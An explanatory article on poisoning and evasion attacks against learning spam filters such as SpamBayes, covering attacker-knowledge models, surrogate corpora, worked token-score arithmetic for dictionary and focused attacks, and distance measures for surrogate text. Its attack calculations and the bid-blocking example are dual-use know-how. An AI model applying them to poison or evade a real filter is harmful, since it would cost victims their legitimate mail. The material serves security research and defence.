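# How attackers use similar text collections to poison and evade spam filters

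## What does an attacker know about a spam filter, and what can stand in for the rest?

A spam filter sends legitimate email, which researchers call ham, to the inbox and unwanted email, or spam, to a folder that few people read. Many filters learn the difference from examples, an approach that the programmer Paul Graham popularised in a 2002 essay. Learning from examples suits email well because spam keeps changing and the filter can adapt to it.

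Spammers can exploit a filter's ability to learn by sending it misleading examples, or by guessing what it has learned and writing messages that get past it. Both attacks would be much easier if spammers could read the victim's mail. They usually can't, so they collect text that resembles it, such as a dictionary, newsgroup posts, or a public archive of email, and use that to plan the attack.

### How a filter trains and retrains

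A spam filter is trained on messages labeled spam or ham. It splits each message into tokens (words or other character strings) and counts how many spam messages and how many ham messages contain each token. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the counts for its tokens into a score and uses that score to label the message. SpamBayes, a free filter that researchers in this field have often attacked, also has an "unsure" label for scores in between.

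A filter of this kind checks which words are present and ignores their order. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrate this with a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same set of words, so the filter cannot tell them apart.

A filter trained only once would soon be out of date. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, therefore model an organisation that runs SpamBayes over all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for instance every week, on what everyone has received. Anyone who knows a user's address can then send mail that influences how the filter treats the following week's mail.

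Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can send messages that the victim will use for training, which they call the contamination assumption. It holds where the filter retrains on everything, and also where a person labels the training mail by hand, since the attacker's messages are spam and will be labeled as such. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attack is harder, because each message must both corrupt the training and be misclassified by the current filter. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and that the attack mail always enters training as spam.

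### Poisoning, evasion and the three axes

Poisoning adds chosen messages to the training set so that the filter learns to misclassify mail. Evasion changes a spam message until a trained filter classifies it as ham. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage (NIST, 2025).

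Barreno and colleagues sort attacks more finely, along three axes. On the axis of influence, an attack is causative if it alters the training data and exploratory if it does not. On the axis of security violation, an integrity attack gets spam into the inbox, while an availability attack keeps the victim from getting at legitimate mail. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one particular message, to indiscriminate ones, for which any of a broad class will do. Their examples for a spam filter pair influence with violation:

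| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Before a campaign, the spammer sends innocent-looking messages made from the campaign's own words, and the filter learns to accept them. | The attacker sends spam that also contains ordinary words, and the filter learns to count those words against legitimate mail. |
| Exploratory | The spammer swaps telltale words for less common synonyms, or alters the headers. | The attacker sends out spam with the victim's address as the sender, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

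Each of these kinds of attack also varies in specificity. An attacker who mixes ordinary words into spam may want the filter to block most of the victim's mail, or only a rival's bid for a contract. A spammer who disguises messages may have a single advertisement to deliver, or may try several campaigns and use whichever gets through.

Some of the four combinations are more promising for an attacker than others. Flooding somebody with bounces hardly involves the filter's learning, and Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training has better ways to do it. Poisoning a filter so that it admits spam usually requires the victim to file the attacker's mail as ham. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, considered that unrealistic for a filter that serves one person or a small organisation, because the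 users have no reason to mislabel their mail and are hard to trick into calling spam legitimate. The paper notes an exception for web-based mail, where some users may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. It is easier to trick users into filing a strange message as spam than into filing spam as legitimate.

That leaves evasion, which Huang and colleagues say real spammers usually choose, and poisoning that makes the filter block ham. Such poisoning helps the spammer because a user whose filter keeps blocking real mail is likely to switch it off, and will then see every advertisement the spammer sends.

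### Which secrets a filter can keep

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) lists five kinds of information an attacker could use: all or part of the training set, how the system turns an email into features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained classifier itself, and the classifier's answers to messages the attacker chooses. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of research on attacks against machine learning, has much the same list but treats the classifier's answers separately. NIST counts access to those answers as a capability rather than knowledge.

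Huang and colleagues advise designers of learning systems to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, since a defence that relies on a secret fails if the secret gets out. Cryptographers therefore publish their ciphers and hide only a key. The assumption was realistic for SpamBayes, because anyone could download its source code. Huang and colleagues also considered whether a random ingredient, such as a random starting state, could serve as the key in a learning system, but they knew of no strong guarantee that it would.

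Features are only slightly easier to hide. Text classifiers so often use single words as features that an attacker would try those first. A designer can choose unusual features and keep them secret, but Huang and colleagues warn that simpler features may approximate them.

It is reasonable to assume that an outsider cannot read a spam filter's training mail, because many organisations already protect their users' data by separate means. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data can rebuild the trained filter exactly, so a designer who considers only that attacker will overestimate what others can do.

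Even so, the training data are only partly secret. Spammers know what spam they have sent to the filter, an insider may know much more, and anyone can learn roughly which words are common in email. Barreno and colleagues point out that the training data must fairly represent real mail, which makes it difficult to keep every aspect of them secret. An attacker can use other people's mail as a substitute, and this works better the more typical the victim's mail is.

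*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) assumes that the attacker has an email account protected by the target filter, which is easy to get if a public email provider runs the filter. The attacker can then send test messages to the account and see which ones the filter marks as spam. Without an account, the attacker can use the true labels of the messages they have collected, but these match the filter's classifications only to the extent that the filter is accurate.

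Sources disagree on how much access an attacker normally has. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats an attacker with no access to the classifier's answers as the most realistic. NIST considers attacks that need only the interfaces open to ordinary users the most practical. For spam, the first view can be right when the filter guards a closed office, and the second when it guards a public webmail service.

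### The surrogate corpus

A surrogate corpus is data that an attacker can get and uses in place of the victim's unseen mail. Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as a list of probabilities, **p**, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that word *i* appears in the next legitimate email the victim receives. An attacker who knows the exact message sets *p*ᵢ to 1 for every word in it and to 0 for every other word, while one who knows nothing treats all possible messages as equally likely. Most real attackers fall between these extremes and can use a surrogate corpus to estimate the probabilities. If a word occurs in 4% of the surrogate messages, 0.04 is a natural guess for *p*ᵢ.

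A dictionary is the crudest source, and the attacker needs to know only the victim's language to choose one. Nelson and colleagues used the English word list of GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker, which has 98,568 entries. A plain word list gives no frequencies, so the attacker can't tell from it which words are common and which are rare. It also lacks much of the slang and many of the misspellings that people use in email.

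Newsgroup posts can supply some of the words that a dictionary lacks. Usenet is a network of public discussion groups where people write much as they do in email. An attacker can rank the words in a large pool of posts by frequency and keep the most common ones. Nelson and colleagues kept 90,000 words, of which about 61,000 were also in the Aspell dictionary, so the newsgroups added about 29,000 new ones.

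Public email collections are an even closer substitute. The corpus that the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) released in 2005 is based on mail from Enron, the failed energy company, and contains 92,189 messages, 52,790 of them spam. Because each message is labeled, an attacker could use such a collection to train a surrogate classifier, an imitation of the target filter, which a word list alone does not allow. (Nelson and colleagues instead used this corpus to represent the victim's mail.) If the target filter was itself trained on a public collection, the attacker has the real training data and needs no substitute data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) treats this as a separate case, in which the attacker knows the data but has to guess the algorithm.

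The attacker's own mail is the remaining source. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) mentions a counterpart in malware research, the honeypot, which is a decoy system that attracts attacks to collect samples. A few decoy email addresses would probably attract much of the same bulk spam as the victim's address does. Legitimate mail, or ham, is harder to collect because the attacker doesn't receive the messages that colleagues and clients send the victim. The attacker must imitate those messages to get the victim's legitimate mail blocked.

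### What "limited knowledge" means

Researchers often say that an attacker who has to work from surrogate data has "limited knowledge". The term covers rather different attackers, and some works use another term for a very similar one.

| Work | Name for the attacker | What the attacker lacks | Source of the surrogate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | limited knowledge | training data, trained classifier | the same distribution as the training data |
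| *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* | limited knowledge | typically the training data and learned parameters | similar sources |
| *Wild Patterns* | limited knowledge, or gray-box | training data, learned parameters | a similar source, ideally the same distribution |
| *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* | limited knowledge | full access to the training data | ideally the same source |
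| *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* | black-box | training data, type of classifier, learned parameters | ideally the same distribution |
| NIST | gray-box | varies; in one common version, the training data | data distributed identically to the training data |

The last column matters most for spam. If the surrogate corpus and the victim's mail come from the same distribution, they differ only by the luck of the draw, and the attacker can shrink the difference by collecting more. If they are merely similar, part of the difference stays however much the attacker collects. A million newsgroup posts are unlikely to contain the name of the victim's accountant. (Kullback-Leibler divergence and total variation distance are two ways to measure the gap that remains.)

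An experimenter can satisfy the stricter assumption by splitting one collection of email in two and giving half to the attacker, but a spammer can't do this. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker could collect suitable spam and legitimate email "from an alternate source". This seems optimistic, since a law firm's legitimate email is unlikely to have the same distribution as a hospital's. Results that rest on the stricter assumption therefore probably overstate how well an attack would work for a spammer using email from another source.

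Sources also use the names for these levels differently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows almost nothing about it but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. The black-box attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* is gray-box under NIST's definitions, because they know the feature set and may have data from the right distribution.

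Papers differ even on what "perfect knowledge" includes. *Wild Patterns* counts the training set as part of it, while *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* does not. This makes little difference for evasion, since an attacker who has the trained classifier doesn't need the training set to compute how it will classify a message. A poisoner needs the training set to predict the result exactly, because the effect of an added message depends on the mail already in the set.

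## How does mail sent by an attacker change what a filter learns?

Anyone can calculate with simple arithmetic how an added message changes SpamBayes, because the trained filter is little more than a table of counts and the formulas that turn those counts into a label are public. These formulas give an attacker great influence over words that rarely appear in the victim's mail, and hardly any over words that appear in it all the time.

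### From counts to token scores

SpamBayes makes tokens from an email's headers as well as its body. According to its developers' *Background Reading*, it tags many header tokens with the name of their header, so a name in the "To" line and the same name in the body can be different tokens. The filter counts how many messages contain a word, not how many times the word occurs, so a word that occurs fifty times in one message counts once.

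The counts give each token a raw score:

raw score = *b* / (*b* + *g*)

Here *b* is the share of the training spam that contains the token, and *g* is the share of the training ham that does. A token found in 2% of the spam and 6% of the ham has a raw score of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 0.25. A score near 0 indicates ham, and a score near 1 indicates spam.

Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* set out this formula and most of the others that SpamBayes uses. He used shares rather than totals because one person's inbox may be 10% spam and another's 90%, and he didn't want that proportion to affect how easily a given message was blocked.

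Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has appeared in exactly one message, a spam, gets a raw score of 1, as if no legitimate email could ever contain it. Robinson therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess:

*f* = (*s* · *x* + *n* · raw score) / (*s* + *n*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of training messages that contain the token, *x* is the score assumed for a token the filter has never seen, and *s* is the weight of that assumption. SpamBayes sets *x* to 0.5 and *s* to 1, the starting values Robinson recommends. The word seen once in spam now scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, and a word never seen scores 0.5.

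With *s* at 1, the prior guess has the weight of a single message. This keeps one stray spam from permanently marking a word as spam, but it has little effect against an attacker who sends a hundred.

### From token scores to a label

When a new message arrives, SpamBayes ignores every token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It selects up to 150 of the remaining tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5. It then combines their scores using R. A. Fisher's method for pooling the results of separate significance tests.

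The filter multiplies the scores of the *n* chosen tokens together and takes −2 times the natural logarithm of the product. It then computes the probability that a chi-square variable with 2*n* degrees of freedom would be at least that large, since chi-square is the standard distribution for judging such a value. Robinson calls this probability *H*. A message with many low-scoring tokens has a tiny product and an *H* near 0, which is evidence that it is ham.

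Multiplication makes *H* sensitive to scores near 0 and rather insensitive to scores near 1. To give spammy words the same weight, the filter repeats the calculation with 1 − *f* in place of *f* and gets a second probability, *S*, which is near 0 when the message contains many of them. The message score combines the two:

*I* = (1 + *H* − *S*) / 2

(The SpamBayes documentation reverses the scales of both *H* and *S*, so that ham has a high *H*.) By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Users can change both thresholds.

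A message can score near the middle because its tokens give no strong evidence, or because they give strong evidence both for and against spam. Robinson's example of the second case is a friend who forwards a spam while discussing spam. SpamBayes started with Graham's scheme, which scored nearly every message close to 0 or 1. SpamBayes' developers found that the messages it misclassified usually had extreme scores too.

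The unsure label also makes the attacker's job easier, because the attacker only has to push a legitimate message's score past 0.15, rather than 0.9, to keep it from being labeled ham. Nelson and colleagues consider ham labeled unsure nearly as bad for the user as ham labeled spam, since a user who must sort through many unsure messages gains little from having a filter.

### What 101 attack messages do to the scores

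SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) advises users to train on recent mail, which includes whatever an attacker has sent. Under the contamination assumption, the attacker writes only the bodies of these messages, and the filter trains on all of them as spam. Huang and colleagues call this an insertion model, in which the attacker has complete control over a few messages and none over the rest.

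Both limits make the attack harder. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker whose messages entered training as ham could do more, because the filter would then learn to admit spam. The limit on headers leaves legitimate mail with some evidence that the attacker can't easily affect. That evidence may help considerably, since SpamBayes' developers found that headers alone were enough to train a very good classifier.

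Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker sends 101 messages, all with the same words in them, and the filter retrains with these added to the spam. They make up 1% of the new training set. What happens to a token depends on its history:

| Training messages with the token before the attack | Score before | Score after, if the attack includes it | Score after, if the attack omits it |
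|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| 10 ham, no spam | 0.045 | 0.905 | 0.045 |
| 100 ham, 5 spam | 0.052 | 0.510 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 ham, 500 spam | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.197 |

The token in the second row, which might be the name of a small supplier, changes from evidence of ham to strong evidence of spam. Before the attack its raw score is 0, which smoothing raises to 0.5 / 11, or 0.045. After the attack it appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, about 2%, and still in only 0.2% of the ham. Its raw score rises to 0.908, which smoothing lowers to 0.905.

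The token in the last row is an everyday word. The attack raises the share of spam containing it from 10% to 11.8%, but 40% of the ham contains it too, so its score hardly changes. The attacker would need 2,500 messages to raise that score to a neutral 0.5. Ten are enough for the supplier's name, and with sixteen its score passes 0.6 and the filter starts to treat it as a sign of spam.

The scores of tokens that the attack omits fall slightly. The everyday word still appears in 500 spam messages, but that is now 500 out of 5,101, so its score falls from 0.200 to 0.197. A token that has never appeared in spam keeps the same score. Nelson and colleagues plotted the token scores of three legitimate messages before and after an attack, and found that the scores of included tokens typically rose a lot while the others fell a little.

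These shifts add up across a message. Suppose a legitimate email has twenty tokens that count toward its score, each either as rare as the supplier's name or as common as the everyday word, and the attack includes all twenty. Before the attack, the email scores below 0.01 whatever the mix of rare and common words. After the attack, it scores 0.01 and is still labeled ham if all twenty words are common. If five are rare, it scores 0.21 and is labeled unsure. If twelve are rare, it scores 0.97 and goes to the spam folder.

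### Why rare words matter together

A single rare word is a poor target because the victim's next message probably won't contain it. Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the words whose scores are easiest to change are also the least likely to appear. The attack still works because there are so many rare words.

Words in email roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about ten times as often as the hundredth. Frequency drops quickly at first and then very slowly, so the many rare words together make up a large share of the text. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed the law exactly, words outside the top 1,000 would make up about 38% of running text, and words outside the top 10,000 about 19%.

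Suppose 10,000 rare words each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a given email, independently. The average email then contains ten of them, and only about one email in 20,000 contains none. If an attacker poisons all 10,000, nearly every message the victim receives will contain a poisoned word, but if the attacker poisons only a hundred, fewer than one message in ten will.

An attacker can poison thousands of words at once because SpamBayes assumes that each token can be scored separately and that only the tokens present in a message should affect its label. Because of the first assumption, a word's score changes just as much when the attack message has 90,000 words as when it has ten. Huang and colleagues note that the attacker has very little power over any one feature, which a message either contains or doesn't, but can influence a great many features with a single email.

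The second assumption leaves the filter with little evidence about rare words. The score of the supplier's name depends on the ten legitimate emails that mention the supplier, and the thousands that don't mention it do not make the score any more stable.

Robinson knew that words are not independent. For example, an email that names a friend who programs in Python is more likely to contain the word "Python". He argued that these dependencies usually help the filter, because related words push a message's score further towards one end or the other. That may well be right for ordinary mail, but Robinson was not considering a sender who chooses words to distort the counts.

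### The best message an attacker could send

If more words do more damage, the attacker's best message should contain as many as possible. Nelson and colleagues turn this intuition into an argument. They treat an email as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each possible word. Working from **p**, the word probabilities for the victim's next legitimate message, the attacker chooses an attack message **a** to make the expected score of that next message, **m**, as high as possible:

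maximise over **a**: E[ *I*ₐ(**m**) ], with **m** drawn from **p**

The subscript means that the filter has trained on **a** as spam. Nelson and colleagues assume a single attack message for simplicity, but the same argument applies to a batch of identical messages.

The best attack message contains every possible word, for two reasons. First, once the number of attack messages is fixed, adding a word such as "invoice" to them changes only that word's token score. Second, the message score *I* never falls when the score of one of its tokens rises. Adding a word to the attack can therefore raise the score of future mail but can't lower it.

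Nobody can send a message containing every possible token, because names, misspellings and product codes make the number of tokens unlimited. What an attacker sends instead depends on **p**, and Nelson and colleagues analyze the two extreme cases.

At one end, the attacker knows almost nothing and treats every possible email as equally likely. The attacker therefore has no reason to favor any word, and approximates the full set of words with a very large list, such as a dictionary of the victim's language. In this dictionary attack, the attacker poisons the filter with messages containing the list, so that legitimate mail in general comes to look like spam. The attack is indiscriminate and suits a spammer who wants the victim to give up on the filter.

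In a focused attack, the attacker knows one particular legitimate message that the victim is going to receive, and poisons the filter with the words expected in it so that the filter blocks the message. Sending every word there is would work no better, because words that the message doesn't contain add nothing.

Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client. The contractor fills spam with the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a standard template, the contractor can guess much of the bid's other wording too. The spam can also contain unrelated words without weakening the effect on the bid.

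In this argument, the attacker's knowledge doesn't affect how much damage is possible. With no limit on length, the same enormous message would be best against every victim, whatever **p** was. Knowledge lets the attacker leave out words without weakening the attack, which is useful only because real messages have to be finite.

Leaving out certain words can make the attack fail. The email with twelve rare words and eight common ones scores 0.97 if the attack includes all twenty. If the attacker misses six of the rare words, those six keep their scores of 0.045 and hold the email's score down to about 0.12, so the filter delivers it as ham. How much a real attacker misses depends on how closely the surrogate corpus resembles the victim's mail.

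### What the argument leaves out

The most obvious omission is message length. An attack message containing the whole Aspell dictionary is roughly a megabyte of plain text, and few emails are that long. An attacker could split the list into ten parts and send 1,010 shorter messages instead of 101 long ones. Each word would still appear in 101 attack messages, and the supplier's name would end up with a score of 0.890 instead of 0.905. But the attack mail would then make up 9% of the training set instead of 1%, which someone might notice.

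Nelson and colleagues also set aside the possibility that a user looks through the training data and deletes the attack messages. They say an attacker could adapt to checks on message size or word distribution, and they deliberately don't pursue that arms race.

The claim that the message score never falls when a token score rises holds if every token counts, but SpamBayes ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a legitimate message might have only two tokens that count, one at 0.05 and the other at 0.39, giving it a score of 0.10. If an attack lifts the second token to 0.41, the filter stops counting it. Only the stronger evidence of legitimacy remains, so the message score drops to 0.05 and the message looks more legitimate than before the attack.

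This can happen only in messages with few informative words. If more than 150 tokens qualify, any token that drops out is replaced by another whose score is at least as high. A large attack also moves the scores of most rare words past the range the filter ignores and out the other side.

In long messages, the limit of 150 tokens also strengthens the effect of rare words, whether the attacker poisoned them or missed them, because the filter picks the tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5. A poisoned rare word at 0.905 is further from 0.5 than an everyday word at 0.228, so the filter picks it first, and it can displace everyday words that would have lowered the message's spam score. A rare word that the attacker missed, at 0.045, is further still from 0.5, so the filter picks it before either.

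Including a word in the attack normally raises its score. Because the formula compares shares of spam and ham, the score can instead fall if spam vastly outnumbers ham in the training set, but this hardly matters in practice. With SpamBayes' default settings, it requires more than seven times as much spam as ham for a single attack message, and more than 307 times as much for 101 attack messages.

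The largest gap in the research concerns attackers between the two extremes, who are the majority. An attacker with a surrogate corpus has only a rough idea of **p** and must choose a limited number of words to send. Nelson and colleagues thought it should be possible to derive the best attack under such a limit, but they left this to future work.

The worked example suggests that a short list would probably do best with words of medium frequency. The attack barely changes the scores of the most common words, and the rarest words seldom appear. A word found in 100 of the 5,000 ham messages is ten times as likely to appear as one found in 10, and 101 attack messages are still enough to cancel its value as evidence of ham. The more messages the attacker can send, the more common the chosen words can be.

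The best list of words is much harder to find exactly, because the effect of each word depends on the other words in the email. Raising one token's score from 0.045 to 0.905 has little effect on an email with nineteen strong signs of ham, but a large effect on one already close to a threshold. The attacker would have to compare combinations of words and know which ones tend to occur together in the victim's mail, which a list of separate word frequencies does not show. Nelson and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in a surrogate corpus of newsgroup posts and kept the top of the list. This shortcut is workable, but the argument does not guarantee that it finds the best list.

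## When is one body of text close enough to another to attack with?

Nelson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could improve on a dictionary by taking words from a source "with distribution closer to the victim's email distribution", such as newsgroup posts. They do not measure how close either source is, which leaves open what "closer" means. The definition matters because a word list can be closer to the victim's mail by a standard measure and still be worse for an attack.

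### Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Suppose the victim's legitimate mail contains four different words, one of them the surname of the victim's accountant. The attacker has three possible substitutes for that mail: some newsgroup posts, a list of all four words, and a list that lacks the surname. In the table, all the words on a list are equally likely.

| Source | meeting | invoice | delivery | Lindqvist | Total variation from victim | KL divergence from victim |
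|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's mail | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0095 |
| Four-word list | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.244 |
| Three-word list | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.217 | infinite |

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, *P* and *Q*, give to the same event. An event here is any set of words. For single words, the distance equals half the sum of the differences:

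TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ · Σ | *P*(*w*) − *Q*(*w*) |

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the victim's mail and the newsgroup posts, it is 0.05, because the word *meeting* has a probability of 0.50 in the mail and 0.45 in the posts, and no other event differs by more. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. If someone picks one of the two sources by a coin toss and shows you a single word from it, your best guess about the source is right with probability (1 + TV) / 2. For the newsgroup posts that is 0.525, only slightly better than the 0.5 you would get by guessing at random.

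Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to data drawn from the first:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) · ln( *P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*) )

For the newsgroup posts, "meeting" contributes 0.5 · ln(0.50 / 0.45) = 0.0527, and "delivery" contributes 0.15 · ln(0.15 / 0.20) = −0.0432. The other two words contribute zero, so the total is 0.0095 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

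A nat is a unit of evidence. On average, each word of the victim's mail gives 0.0095 nats of evidence that the mail didn't come from the newsgroups. Odds of 20 to 1 take about 3 nats, so a reader would typically need about 310 words to be that confident. To rule out the four-word list with the same confidence, the reader would need only about 12 words.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.0101 from the newsgroup posts to the victim's mail and 0.0095 in the other direction. The three-word list gives "Lindqvist" a probability of zero, so one occurrence of the name proves that the text came from somewhere else, and the divergence from the victim's mail to the list is infinite. From the list to the victim's mail it is finite, at only 0.166, because every word on the list occurs in the victim's mail.

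Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 )

The inequality limits TV to at most 0.069 for the newsgroup posts, where the true distance is 0.05, and at most 0.35 for the four-word list, where the true distance is 0.30. TV is the same in both directions, so KL in either direction can be used to limit it. For the three-word list, KL is finite in only one direction, which gives a limit of 0.29. The inequality can't be used to limit KL from TV, because KL can be infinite even when TV is tiny.

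The three-word list is closer to the victim's mail than the four-word list by total variation (0.217 versus 0.30). An attacker should still prefer the four-word list, because it contains every word the victim's correspondents use. KL divergence ranks the two lists correctly, but it is infinite whenever a list lacks a word that appears in the victim's mail, however rare that word is.

### From distance to coverage

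A dictionary attack depends on coverage, the share of tokens in the victim's legitimate mail that appear on the attacker's word list. Both four-word sources cover 100% of those tokens, and the three-word list covers 95%. How often a word occurs in the source doesn't matter, because every attack message contains the whole list.

Total variation gives a limit on how much a list can miss. Let *L* be the attacker's list, *P* the distribution of tokens in the victim's legitimate mail, and *Q* the distribution of tokens in the surrogate corpus. "The token is not in *L*" is an event, and no event differs in probability between *P* and *Q* by more than the TV between them. So

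*P*(not in *L*) ≤ *Q*(not in *L*) + TV(*P*, *Q*)

The share of the victim's tokens that a word list misses is at most the share of the surrogate's tokens it misses plus the total variation (TV) distance between the two collections. Suppose an attacker's list contains the most common words from a pool of newsgroup posts, and these words make up 97% of the pool's text. If the TV distance between the posts and the victim's mail is 0.10, the list misses at most 3% + 10% = 13% of the victim's tokens.

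(The word probabilities **p** in the argument for the optimal attack are not quite the distribution this needs. They add up to the expected number of different words in a message, not to 1. Dividing each of them by that total gives a suitable *P*.)

The attacker can find the first term on the right by building the list from half of the posts and counting the words in the other half that are missing from the list. The attacker can't compute the second term without the victim's mail. An attacker with several public mailboxes could measure how far apart they are and hope that the victim's mailbox is no farther from them than they are from each other.

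The limit is often far too high, because TV also counts differences that don't hurt the attacker. If the victim writes "invoice" ten times as often as people do in newsgroups, TV goes up, but the word is on the list either way. For example, suppose the victim's vocabulary is 100,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and the attacker's list is a dictionary of the same words, all equally likely. The TV between them is about 0.71, so the limit on the share of the victim's tokens missing from the list is 71%, even though none are missing.

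One way to avoid this is to drop the assumption that the listed words are equally likely, which the attacker never made. Keeping the victim's own frequencies for those words and scaling them up to add to 1 gives a distribution as close to the victim's mail as the list allows. Its total variation distance (TV) from the victim's mail is the share of tokens that the list misses. One minus coverage is therefore a TV, without the part that came from assuming equal frequencies.

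Even so, two lists with the same coverage can do different amounts of damage. The email in the earlier example has twelve rare words and eight everyday ones, so missing any one of them leaves coverage at 95%. If the attacker misses a rare word, the score falls from 0.97 to 0.88 and the filter labels the email "unsure" instead of spam. Missing an everyday word would hardly change the score. The words a surrogate corpus lacks are mostly rare ones, such as names and project titles, which weakens the attack.

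The header tokens that SpamBayes tags also limit how much of a message a list of body words can cover. If these tokens make up a fifth of a message, the list can cover at most four fifths of it.

### What the spam studies have measured

In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) repeats that newsgroup text has a distribution closer to the victim's, as do Huang and colleagues. He also counts the tokens shared with the TREC corpus, which serves as the victim's mail in these experiments. The corpus contains about 16,100 words from the Aspell dictionary and about 26,600 from the list of 90,000 newsgroup words.

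These counts agree with the attack results, in which the newsgroup list did more damage. But they don't measure coverage, because each shared word counts once, whether it occurs in ten thousand messages or in one. More than half of the TREC corpus is also spam, and the attacker wants the words in the ham.

A large difference in shared words can become a small difference in coverage. Suppose the victim's mail had 100,000 different words that followed Zipf's law, and each list happened to share the most common ones. The 16,100 words would make up about 85% of the text and the 26,600 words about 89%. The newsgroup list would have 65% more words in common with the mail and cover only four percentage points more of it. (Real lists also miss some common words, so their coverage would be lower.)

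Nelson and colleagues reported that the two lists share about 61,000 words, but the thesis also casts doubt on this figure, since it gives about 26,800 for lists of the same sizes. If the later figure is right, the newsgroups contributed some 63,000 words that the dictionary lacks, more than twice as many as the earlier figure implies.

The experiments on focused attacks come closer to measuring coverage. Nelson varies the percentage of the target message's tokens that the attacker knows, which is the coverage of that one message. Any researcher with the word lists and the TREC ham could easily make the corresponding measurement for the dictionary attack by calculating the share of each message's tokens that are on the list.

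KL divergence would be a poor substitute for that count. Almost any two real corpora each contain words the other lacks, so the divergence is infinite in both directions. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every unseen word a small probability, but the result then depends on the probability chosen. Suppose 5% of the victim's tokens are missing from the surrogate corpus and the two are otherwise identical. The divergence is 0.15 nats if smoothing gives the missing words a total probability of one in a thousand and 0.49 nats if it gives them one in a million, even though the attacker's word list is the same in both cases.

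### Why whole messages look so far apart

The distances so far have been between single words. Comparing the distribution of the victim's messages with that of the surrogate's is misleading, even though a spam filter classifies messages.

If 5% of the victim's tokens are missing from the surrogate corpus and each message has 100 tokens drawn independently, the chance that all 100 are in the surrogate is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The other 99.4% of the victim's messages contain at least one token that no surrogate message contains. The total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions of messages is therefore at least 0.994, close to the maximum of 1.

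The surrogate corpus is useful to an attacker, although that figure alone would suggest otherwise. It contains about 95% of the tokens in an average message, and at least 90% of the tokens in roughly 99% of messages. An attacker who poisoned the surrogate's whole vocabulary would affect nearly every word the victim receives.

KL divergence behaves the same way. For independent tokens it adds up, so that *n* tokens have *n* times the divergence of one:

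KL(*P*ⁿ ‖ *Q*ⁿ) = *n* · KL(*P* ‖ *Q*)

The newsgroup posts in the four-word example were very close to the victim's mail, at 0.0095 nats per word. Over a 100-word message this adds up to 0.95 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.69, while the actual distance is roughly 0.5. By 210 words the limit reaches 1, the largest value the distance can take, so the inequality no longer restricts it.

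A guarantee about whole training sets would let an attacker use a surrogate corpus to estimate how often an attack would succeed. The attacker could train a copy of SpamBayes on the surrogate, poison it, and record how often the attack works. Whether it works depends on both the training set and the next message. If the surrogate's joint distribution over the two were within a TV distance of 0.1 of the victim's, an attack that worked 90% of the time in testing would work at least 80% of the time against the victim.

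But a training set of 10,000 messages with 100 words each has a million words, so at 0.0095 nats per word, the total divergence is about 9,500 nats. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1 using Pinsker's inequality, the attacker would need a surrogate within 0.00000002 nats per word of the victim's mail. Two successive months of the same person's mail would surely differ by more than that.

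Real messages aren't independent. Replies repeat the words of the message they answer, and a newsletter uses the same footer every week. This dependence changes the sum, because each word adds only the divergence that remains once the earlier words are known. But a guarantee about a million words would hold only if the repetition were extreme.

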